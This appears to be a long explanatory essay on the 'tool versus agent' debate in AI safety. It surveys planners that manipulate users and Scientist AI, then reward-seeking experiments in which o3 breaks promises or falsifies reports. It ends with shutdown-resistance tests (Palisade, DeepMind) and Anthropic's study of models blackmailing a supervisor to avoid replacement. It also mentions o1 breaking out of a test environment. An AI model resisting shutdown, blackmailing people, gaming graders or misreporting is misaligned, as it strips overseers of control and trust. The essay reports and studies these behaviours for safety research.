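Armstrong adds that a planner would avoid any plan that people would abandon halfway. A plan to kill people one at a time would achieve little, since the planner's users would become suspicious after the first two deaths. High-scoring plans are ones that people will not want to stop, or cannot stop in time. Many would also keep using the planner, because a superintelligent adviser is a valuable resource. A ten-year plan for the liver drug might depend on the planner at every stage, which would give the laboratory a reason to resist shutting it down. Armstrong concludes that a tool is only slightly safer than an agent.

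The extent of these problems depends on what the score measures. Suppose the laboratory's planner is choosing between two reports, and there will be a cure only if the laboratory follows the plan.

| | Plan A, with a frank report | Plan B, with an enticing report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cure if the laboratory follows the plan | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that the laboratory follows it after reading the report | 50% | 95% |
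| Chance of a cure if the planner displays the report | 30% | 38% |

A planner that scores each plan as if the laboratory will follow it chooses treatment A. A second planner, which scores what will happen after it displays each report, chooses B, even though B is the worse treatment. Both planners only put text on a screen, but the second is an agent because it chooses which report to display by predicting the results of displaying it.

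Eric Drexler, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, made this distinction in general terms in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019): "Optimized advice need not be optimized to induce its acceptance". He argued that an oracle could set out options with their costs, benefits and risks without trying to influence the choice. He conceded that competition might still favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing".

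A programmer can write the safer rule into a planner like Karnofsky's, but a trained neural network may have no separate line of code that sets what to score. If a company rewards the network whenever customers accept its advice, training will favour enticing reports whether or not the company wants them.

### What a powerful search can find

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that a tool's search could go wrong by finding a solution that satisfies the criterion in a way nobody intended. In one of his examples, researchers used an evolutionary search to design a circuit to produce an oscillating signal. The winning circuit worked as a radio, using the tracks on its circuit board to pick up signals from nearby computers.

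The search process could also become dangerous. A sophisticated program might plan its own search, deciding which methods to try, what data to gather and how to use its computers. The best plan for finding an answer might start with acquiring more computers and preventing people from interrupting the search. The tool would then be acting as an agent before it displayed anything, so the user would be rejecting its recommendation too late to prevent those actions.

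If the drug planner can choose only the order in which it examines molecules, it cannot take over a hospital's computers as part of its search, but it might if it can run any command on a networked machine. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest for a system that can act on the world while it looks for an answer and can predict the effects of its actions. Karnofsky had ruled out most such actions by fixing the data and allowing at most a few safe ways to collect more, but this could also make the tool less useful for problems that require new experiments.

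### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler argued that people could get every benefit of general AI from "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of services that each perform a limited task. Some services would develop new ones, so AI could improve rapidly without any single system rewriting itself. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and progress would not depend on them.

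For the liver drug, one service could propose molecules, a second could estimate their toxicity, a third could work out how to make them, and a fourth could check the others' work for mistakes. Each would stop when it finished its task, and chemists would decide what to do next. Drexler thought this kind of human oversight added value rather than getting in the way, since the chemists know what they want from the drug.

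Drexler's favourite example of a safe but potentially superintelligent service was translation. A translator works better if it knows a lot about the world, but its task is still only to translate. This is a useful answer to the problem that a language model cannot easily avoid learning about off switches, because in Drexler's view designers can limit a system's task without limiting its knowledge.

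A collection of safe services could still behave like an agent. Suppose another program passes the results from one drug service to the next and repeats the cycle until patients recover. The program doesn't compare staying on with shutting down if it follows a fixed schedule, but it may start making that comparison if it can change the schedule to get better results. Drexler wrote that the services model brings "ample risks" and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour needed further study.

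### Which disagreements are about words?

Karnofsky admitted that one could fit a utility function to any behaviour, including that of Google Maps. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that people could "quibble about terminology" as long as they accepted that an oracle needs powerful optimisation. Both would agree that the drug planner ranks molecules by predicted benefit. Whether to call this a goal is a question about words and doesn't affect what the planner does.

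Once a script orders the molecules that the predictor rates highest, whether the laboratory has a tool or an agent also depends partly on what "the AI" refers to. It could mean the predictor alone or the predictor and the script together.

The substantive disagreements are about what a system ranks, what it can affect and how developers trained it. In the drug example, these three factors determine whether the system has a reason to avoid being switched off.

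| System | What it selects by predicted outcome | Reason to avoid shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Nothing | None from its task |
| Planner that scores plans as if people will follow them | The plan it displays | None, though the plan may call for people to keep it running |
| Planner that scores its reports by their effects | The report it displays | Yes, if later reports would also add to its score |
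| Agent | Its next action | Yes, if it has work left to do and can affect the switch |

In the table, the predictor avoids the problem most completely, but that assumes developers can build one that only predicts. It would also need to be good enough that people would not prefer an agent.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a way to build such a predictor, called Scientist AI. They argue that dangerous agency depends on intelligence, the ability to act in the world (*affordances*) and goal-directedness, and that removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and be able to do little except report probabilities.

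Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another when nothing else distinguishes them. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but giving one class double weight in training creates one. This very broad definition would cover a toxicity test designed to err on the side of caution, even though such a test has no incentive to stay on.

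Scientist AI has two main parts. A *world model* generates theories that could explain the data, and an *inference machine* uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Suppose there are two theories about how the liver drug works. The first has a probability of 70%, and if it is correct the drug has an 80% chance of helping. The second has a probability of 30%, and if it is correct the chance is only 10%. The estimate is then

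0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

A planner would then look for something with a better chance than 59%, but Scientist AI stops there. Its training objective has a single best solution, fixed by the data and its starting probabilities, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer because of the effects it would have. A real neural network would only approximate that solution.

The design also treats text as evidence, whereas an ordinary language model learns to write what people would write. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The system records that the company said this, and separately estimates whether the product is safe. Similarly, the system would treat a story in which a computer begs not to be switched off as evidence about what people write, and would have no reason to imitate the computer.

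Bengio and colleagues argue that this kind of system could even design experiments, by looking for tests that are likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct. With odds of 70 to 30, the uncertainty about the two drug theories is 0.88 bits. A blood test that comes out positive 90% of the time under the first theory and 20% of the time under the second would reduce that uncertainty by 0.35 bits on average. A test with the same chance of a positive result under both theories would not reduce it at all. The system would suggest the more informative tests more often, and people would carry them out.

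The system is again selecting by outcome, because it favours experiments for what people would learn from them. Bengio and colleagues recognise that it might favour a test that tampers with the source of the information. They propose excluding such tests and treating the AI's own computations as outside the world it models.

Predictions can also influence what they predict. If Scientist AI publishes a 5% chance that a drug trial will succeed, the investors may withdraw and the trial will probably fail. If it publishes 60%, they may stay, and the chance may really be 60%. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so a system free to choose between them could steer events without being wrong. The proposed solution is to have the system predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, but that forecast may stop being accurate once the investors read it.

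As further precautions against hidden goals, the proposed system keeps no memory from one question to the next and initially gives simpler theories more probability. A theory that needs ten extra bits to describe a secret agenda therefore begins 2^10, or 1,024, times less likely. This penalty applies to theories in the world model, so it doesn't guarantee that the network approximating the model has no agenda. Bengio and colleagues call for more research on this.

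They also accept that Tallinn's 2011 point applies to Scientist AI. Somebody could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, carrying out the answer and feeding back the results.

### Progress since 2025

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero describe the aim as separating understanding from "preference over how the world unfolds". In July 2026, LawZero announced a formal safety argument in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*.

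*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out that argument. Its main requirement is *consequence-invariant* training, which means developers never reward or select a version of the predictor because of what happened after people used its predictions. Suppose a forecast leads the laboratory to abandon a molecule, and the decision turns out well. The developers may add the outcome to the data for a future predictor, but they may not use it to adjust the current one or to choose between saved versions. This rule removes the pressure that would teach the drug planner to write enticing reports.

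A separate guardrail, written in code that people can inspect, releases or withholds each answer. It uses the predictor to compare the chance of harm in each case. If releasing a recipe would raise the risk from 0.1% to 2%, the odds of harm would rise about twentyfold, and a guardrail that allowed only a tenfold rise would withhold it. So the complete system selects answers by their predicted outcomes, but the selection happens outside the predictor and follows a stated rule.

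Bengio and colleagues then prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If possible predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most R times C. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the limit is 1, which gives no reassurance.

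The result is therefore only as good as the reasons for thinking both numbers are small. The main reason to expect a small C is that consequence-invariant training doesn't reward causing harm. R is thought to be small mainly because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a dangerous plan had to get past 20 safety checks, each with an independent 10% chance of failing. The chance of all 20 failing would be 1 in 10^20. But a neural network's mistakes often share a cause. If one error about a class of chemicals made all 20 checks fail together, the chance could be as high as 10%.

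The paper also leaves open whether the network could contain a hidden process with aims of its own. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a process would either show up in the system's explanations or have to keep up a pattern of errors that training penalises. Their guarantee does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, agents that people build around the predictor, or several predictors interacting. They specify what the step that turns ordinary text into labelled statements must achieve, but do not provide a finished algorithm. The 2026 work is a design and a safety argument rather than a trained system, so nobody can yet test whether such a system would find drugs as well as an agent does.

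Researchers can already test whether existing models have some of the properties that Scientist AI needs. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether leading language models give the same probability when they answer directly as when they combine the probabilities of several explanations. It cites earlier work in which language models broke simpler rules, such as the rule that the chances of a statement being true and being false must add up to 100%. If a model gave the liver drug a 75% chance of helping when asked directly, but its figures for the two theories implied 59%, the chemists' decision could depend on how they phrased the question.

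## Do AI systems stay tools once people build and sell them?

Even if developers can build an AI that only predicts or advises, their customers may prefer an agent that does the work. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that customers usually would, and that agents would also become better than tools at thinking. The essay was a response to Karnofsky's proposal that general AI should work like Google Maps. The "want" in the title is a figure of speech for the pressure on people to build and buy agents.

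### The cost of waiting for a person

The economic half of the argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the other steps come to take up most of the time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a share-trading program's decisions, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed.

Suppose the software in the drug laboratory takes 10 hours to choose a molecule, and a chemist then takes 2 hours to approve it. If the software becomes 100 times faster, a round takes 2.1 hours instead of 12, and the chemist's approval takes up 95% of that time. Without the chemist, a round would take six minutes. So the faster the software gets, the more speed the laboratory gives up by keeping the chemist.

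People can also become the weaker part of a team with a machine. In "advanced chess", players use chess programs during the game. According to Branwen, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, more and more wins came from exploiting the human opponent's errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who approve a machine's choices all day may also lose the skill they would need to spot a bad one.

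Some products change from tool to agent without looking any different. YouTube's recommender used to predict which video a person would watch next. Google later trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for what happened after each recommendation. Viewers still saw a list of videos, but the recommender now chose those videos for their effects on viewers.

Branwen conceded that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents, but expected the pressure to adopt them to remain. His essay lists Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* as a contrary view. Drexler expected specialised tools to win in the market anyway.

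### Choosing what to learn

Branwen also claims that agents learn better because they can choose their data. Suppose the laboratory knows that a drug becomes toxic at some dose between 0 and 1,024 milligrams. If it tests doses at random, it will need about a thousand tests to find the threshold to within a milligram or so. If it tests 512 first, then 256 or 768 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range, it will need ten.

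Branwen also cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which took it to about professional level. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which led it to positions that nobody had recorded.

The essay adds a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can always choose only to answer, and then it performs as well as a tool. It does better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough training to learn when not to act, and people are nervous about agents because they might not learn this.

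A larger problem is that the essay counts many things as actions, including a network's choice of which part of a picture to examine closely and how long to keep computing. These choices improve performance but, like an oracle's choices about how to think, they need not concern anything outside the computer. The argument from intelligence therefore shows that good tools will make many internal decisions, but it gives less reason to think they must act in the world, except where they need new data that only an experiment can provide.

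*Tools want to become agents* extends Armstrong's point that a planner is itself a valuable resource. It argues that the best plan a planning tool can find may be to put the tool in charge.

### From predicting text to doing tasks

For several years, events only partly supported Branwen's essay. The most capable general systems were language models that had learned only from a fixed body of text, and Branwen had expected such systems to fall behind. Branwen later added that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could imitate agents surprisingly well although it had learned only to predict.

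Developers then began to train the models on results. Lambert (2026) traces the change in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI had people write example answers and compare other answers, trained a second network to predict their preferences, and rewarded the language model for answers the second network scored highly. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, learned largely from problems whose answers a program could check. Developers now train models on about a million practice environments, many of which require them to use software over many steps.

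Lambert reports that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pretraining on balance. Reflection AI pretrained Beam, a recent model, on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks. It then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, which is at least 1.7 times as much chip time. During reinforcement learning, the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks.

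Developers also put the models inside programs that run them in a loop. Such a program sends the model a task and a list of commands it may use. The model writes a command, the program carries it out and sends back the result, and this continues until the model signals that the task is finished. This program is much like the "master" program that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the abilities of such agents by their *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to add longer ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the time horizon of the best public models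 at up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure in March 2025 was about an hour.

In November, METR estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. Its older estimate, a doubling every seven months, is a little over threefold. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Reinforcement learning now takes up that share, but progress had not slowed by November.

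A model with a time horizon of 27 hours can't necessarily do every job that takes a person 27 hours. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and so supply training rewards. Agents may improve more slowly where success is hard to check, and people may keep using AI as an adviser for that work.

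Even in programming, people are still involved. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, in Decrypt). Branwen was right that developers would build agents and customers would want them, but the prediction that people would drop out because they slow the work down has so far come true only in some areas.

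*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two explanations for the shift from tools to agents. The first is that companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense. The second is that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven, so engineers can't get a docile tool just because they want one. The site's example is o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If only the business explanation is true, companies could go back to tools whenever they wanted. The second explanation would be much worse for the calculator analogy, because it would mean that goals can appear without anyone putting them there.

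### Do models acquire goals in training?

Part of the question is how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal that someone gives it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind, measured what models could do on small subtasks, then tested whether they used those abilities in a larger task that needed them. A model that can measure blocks accurately, but doesn't do so when asked to build the tallest possible tower, is not fully goal-directed. Most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed, and encouraging prompts helped only moderately. The models' goal-directedness scores were fairly consistent across tasks, so goal-directedness seems to be a real property, distinct from ability.

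That test can't show whether a model has a goal of its own. To find out, researchers need a situation in which the goal its developers intended and some other goal lead to different behaviour. The obvious candidate is a high score from the *grader*, the automated process that rewards the model in training. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues high scores behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended goal.

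Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They changed those beliefs and checked whether the model's behaviour changed too.

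The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, meeting transcripts and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of programming and users preferred the opposite, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers used documents because a model may recognise a test if the grader's preferences are simply stated in a prompt. The documents never described how an AI behaved, so the models could not imitate an example.

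If R is how often a copy uses the style in question, the measure is

gap = R(grader likes it, users don't) − R(users like it, grader doesn't).

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference over the users'. The method sets the two against each other because a model that learned only the grader's preference might follow it because it believed users shared it. The researchers first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, but it did less well with the model trained to please users.

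They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either against European law. This suggests the later versions were not just more easily swayed by documents.

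One experiment tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. Some of the documents described the grader as rewarding finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, while others described the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
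|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. The belief that the grader wanted honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

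A late version of o3 that works out what the grader wants and acts accordingly has a goal its developers did not choose, which is hard to reconcile with step 3 of the analogy. But the goal may be narrow. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as dependent on the situation, and a model may do it in programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation. Reward-seeking also doesn't imply a wish to avoid shutdown. A reward-seeker would shut down if it expected a high score for doing so, though it would have a reason not to if it expected a high score for finishing its task.

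The evidence comes from one training run of one model, on mostly short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Its training may never have produced reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could come from a poor set-up.

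### Why varied training might matter

Developers train models on many kinds of task so they learn general skills instead of tricks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

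Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts in a single environment. A trick that works only there can earn a reward on all 1,000. If the developers spread the same attempts evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn a reward on at most ten attempts, while a strategy that works in all of them, such as "work out what the grader is checking and provide it", can still earn a reward on all 1,000.

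*Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model that also accounts for how rare reward-seeking is at the start. The rarer it is, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates. The boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold fall in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

Doing what the user meant is also a general strategy, and it would earn as much reward as reward-seeking wherever the grader is accurate. Reward-seeking does better only where the grader makes mistakes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. So varied training gives developers a reason to improve their graders, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to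 seek reward.

Developers may also be able to see such habits coming. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an idea from population genetics. Training's push towards a behaviour is

push = constant × prevalence × advantage,

where prevalence is how common the behaviour is before reinforcement learning and advantage is how much better it scores. A habit found in 10% of answers with an advantage of 0.2 gets the same push as one found in 1% with an advantage of 2. Using measurements from before training, Beam's developers predicted whether various bad habits would grow or shrink under different rewards, and changed the rewards to suppress some of them. The examples they give are mostly matters of style, such as needless formatting. Reward-seeking would be harder to handle this way, because developers have to be able to recognise a behaviour before they can measure how common it is.

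### Choosing how much autonomy to grant

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people can keep control of AI without halting its development. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal, but over decades, as people and institutions learned to use them. They expect AI to spread slowly through work where mistakes have serious consequences. In a follow-up that September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they stressed that a normal technology can still have large and unpredictable effects.

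Narayanan and Kapoor reject the choice between a person who approves every action and a machine that nobody supervises. Engineers already have many methods in between, such as audits, automatic cut-offs and limits on what a program may access. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of control, and they think companies have a commercial reason to provide it. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo has prospered with a good safety record, while Cruise did not survive the consequences of a serious accident.

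This is a good answer to the argument from Amdahl's law. Suppose the drug laboratory's chemist reviews one round in 20 instead of every round. The two-hour review then adds an average of six minutes per round, so a round takes 12 minutes and the laboratory works 60 times faster than it originally did, which is half the speed-up it would get without the chemist. But a random check would catch only one dangerous order in 20 before it went out. The laboratory could catch more by having software pick out the orders that most need a chemist's attention.

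Checks work less well against reward-seeking, because a model that behaves well when it expects a check may behave differently when it expects none. The late version of o3 was very sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted. Limits on access don't have this weakness, since they restrict what a model can do whatever its reasons. But customers pay for agents that can read their email, run programs and spend money, so each limit also removes something they wanted.

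### Proposals to build tools instead

Some people doubt that companies will restrain themselves unless the law requires it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, made the fullest case for this view in *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025). He takes AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence" instead of the usual "artificial general intelligence", and argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He uses "Tool AI" for systems that lack at least one of these. A system that predicts extremely well how proteins fold would qualify because it is narrow, as would a very knowledgeable system that only answers questions, because it is passive.

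Aguirre's proposal includes legal caps on the computing power used to train or run a system. Developers whose systems combined all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Systems that were clearly weak, narrow or passive would face lighter rules. Aguirre accepts much of Branwen's economic argument and would use the law to change which products are profitable.

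Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face take a different approach in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control the user gives up, from programs whose output affects nothing else to agents that write and run their own code without human constraints. The last kind is the only one they oppose building, and they see benefits in agents that leave some control with people. Bengio proposes a third approach with Scientist AI, a non-agentic system meant to be useful enough that people will want it.

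A customer could easily turn a passive question-answerer that met Aguirre's terms into an agent by running it in a loop, and all of these proposals have to deal with that. Rules that covered only the model would miss this, so regulators would also have to watch what people connect it to. A limit on computing power is easier to enforce, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, but it restricts powerful tools along with powerful agents.

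## What have AI systems done when told they would be shut down?

Until 2025, defenders of the calculator analogy could say they knew of no AI system that resisted being switched off. *Why Instrumental Goals are not a big AI Safety Problem*, a LessWrong post, makes this case. Go programs play far better than people, and language models predict text well, but neither does anything to stay on. Automated trading systems make decisions involving a lot of money, yet they are easy to stop because their designers wanted them to be easy to stop.

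We can't learn much from these examples about planning systems that know somebody can switch them off. The Go program is in the same position as Deep Blue, and a language model that only predicts text cannot reach its own switch. One reader replied that the problem should not arise until an AI is capable enough to manipulate its off switch. The post concedes that a single agent acting in the real world might be a problem, but predicts that people wouldn't want to build one, because an AI focused on a narrow job would do that job more efficiently. Companies have since built software agents that know what a shutdown is and can sometimes reach the files that control it, so researchers can test the claim directly.

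### Palisade's arithmetic test

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive test so far. A model had to solve a short list of mathematics problems on an isolated computer, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the machine down. The model could run it anyway and leave its task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown. The researchers tested 13 models. BlueDot, which offers courses on AI safety, reports that there were 1,000 runs in each condition.

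OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the researchers gave the models a task and no indication that a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

The researchers then told the models in the user's message to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they added that the model should do so even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when they wrote that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

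Models also resisted shutdown more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes before a conversation begins, than when it was in the user's message. This is odd, because developers generally train models to give the system prompt more authority. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% after a stricter instruction. This seems to contradict the figures above, but it would make sense if the stricter instruction was in the system prompt.

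As far as anyone knows, neither OpenAI nor xAI built this behaviour in, so it refutes the broad rule that machines resist shutdown only if someone designed them to keep running. The test leaves open whether an AI without goals would resist, because every model in it had a task from its user.

### Were the instructions unclear?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, suspected that the models were unsure which instruction took priority. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda rebuilt the test from Palisade's published transcripts and ran it mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to fetch the next problem. A model that first tried to save its answers counted as non-compliant even if it then let the shutdown happen, so their figures are not directly comparable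 with Palisade's.

| Version of the test | Models | Runs per model | Complied at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,000 | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,000 | 84% |
| Told that the shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini | 1,000 for Gemini, 500 for the others | 100% |
| As above, and told that a newer model will replace it | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini | 1,000 for Gemini, 500 for the others | 100% |
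| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini | 1,000 for Gemini, 500 for the others | 100% |

The researchers also read the reasoning Gemini wrote after the shutdown message. When Gemini did not comply despite being told in advance to allow a shutdown, it always wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress. Sometimes it did nothing because it thought this was the right way to accept the shutdown, but in this test a model could comply only by fetching the next problem. The clearer instructions corrected both misunderstandings.

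When no model resists in 1,000 runs, the true rate of resistance could still be slightly above zero. If it were 0.3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no resistance (0.997^1,000), so a rate much above 0.3% is unlikely. For o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs each, the corresponding limit is 0.6%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that resistance might reappear with more runs or in a modified test.

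Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Live Science reports that its researchers considered survival behaviour and unclear instructions as explanations, but thought these "can't be the whole explanation". When Google DeepMind used Palisade's instructions in its own version of the test, they again worked less well than DeepMind's. The two groups therefore got different results mainly because they wrote different instructions.

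A participant in a one-week BlueDot project repeated both experiments on o4-mini, with 100 runs each. With Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, the model resisted in about 15% of runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's study. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so the studies may have differed slightly in some other way. With DeepMind's wording, the model resisted in none of the 100 runs.

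These results count heavily against the idea that the models have a strong wish to survive. We would expect a model with such a wish to resist when it learned that a newer model would replace it, and to mind a shutdown just as much after finishing its task. But the results don't count against the theoretical argument that a planner has a reason to stay on until its task is finished. Putting shutdown first in the instructions is like penalizing the delivery van for blocking its switch.

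A commenter on the DeepMind post made a similar point, arguing that the models had worked out that avoiding shutdown would help with their task but did not treat this as a strong enough reason to override an explicit instruction. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a model might have this reason only within a single task, and that this is much less worrying than a goal that carries over from one situation to another. If people can set a model's priorities in plain language, they can put shutdown first every time. The commenter replied that a model that rediscovers the value of staying on in every new session is about as dangerous as one with a lasting goal.

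Their disagreement is about whether written priorities will hold in situations their writers didn't foresee. DeepMind's wording worked because it specifically addressed shutdown. Someone in the discussion asked whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent would also have stopped the resistance. The reply was that it wouldn't, because the user's intent would be unclear to the model in such a strange situation.

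Another commenter doubted that the original instructions were very unclear. The commenter argued that if a teacher gives a pupil a quiz and says to let anyone take the pupil's pen, the pupil does not hide it. A DeepMind researcher thought an escape room was a better comparison. A player who hears that picking up the key will end the game may reasonably suspect that the real puzzle is to get the key without ending the game. The escape room comparison explains why a model might misread the test, but models may also misread strange situations outside tests, which DeepMind's researchers describe as a real risk of accidents.

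The last row of the table best supports the calculator analogy. The models stopped once they had nothing left to do, as the analogy predicts for a system without goals. But people use agents to do tasks, and may need to stop them halfway. A calculator can be switched off in the middle of a sum without an instruction that shutdown takes priority.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to draw larger conclusions from Palisade's study: the task involved no serious harm, it was a single task in a single study, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions eliminated that resistance. These are good reasons not to infer that future AIs would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. But the point about Grok 4 holds only for runs in which the researchers had told the models to allow the shutdown. Without that instruction, the three most capable models all resisted nearly every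 time.

### A model facing replacement

Anthropic's June 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested what models would do to people who planned to replace them. According to the AI Accelerator Institute, the researchers put 16 models in simulated companies and gave each one access to email and a routine business goal. Claude Opus 4 could learn from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Most of the other models did the same after the researchers adjusted the scenario for them.

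To learn whether the models were protecting their assigned goal or their own position, the researchers varied the threats to each separately. In some versions, the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal. In others, the model faced only replacement, and some models still blackmailed the supervisor. No model did so in control versions with neither a goal conflict nor a threat to the model. Instructions not to harm people made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

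The versions with only a threat of replacement are harder to explain with the analogy than Palisade's test is, because in those versions the model was given no specific goal that blackmail would serve. The model probably still had habits from its training and so was not goal-free, as a defender of the analogy could point out. If so, leaving the goal out of the instructions is not enough to produce a goal-free system.

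The scenario was also contrived. The emails gave the model very little to work with besides a threat, a secret and a deadline. According to Fortune (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that the risk of models scheming to preserve themselves fell to almost nothing when the prompts in such tests did not stress the importance of the model's goal. The team added that businesses almost never stress this in their prompts. The 2025 study is therefore better evidence that models can behave this way than of how often they would do so at work.

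### Newer models and other kinds of test

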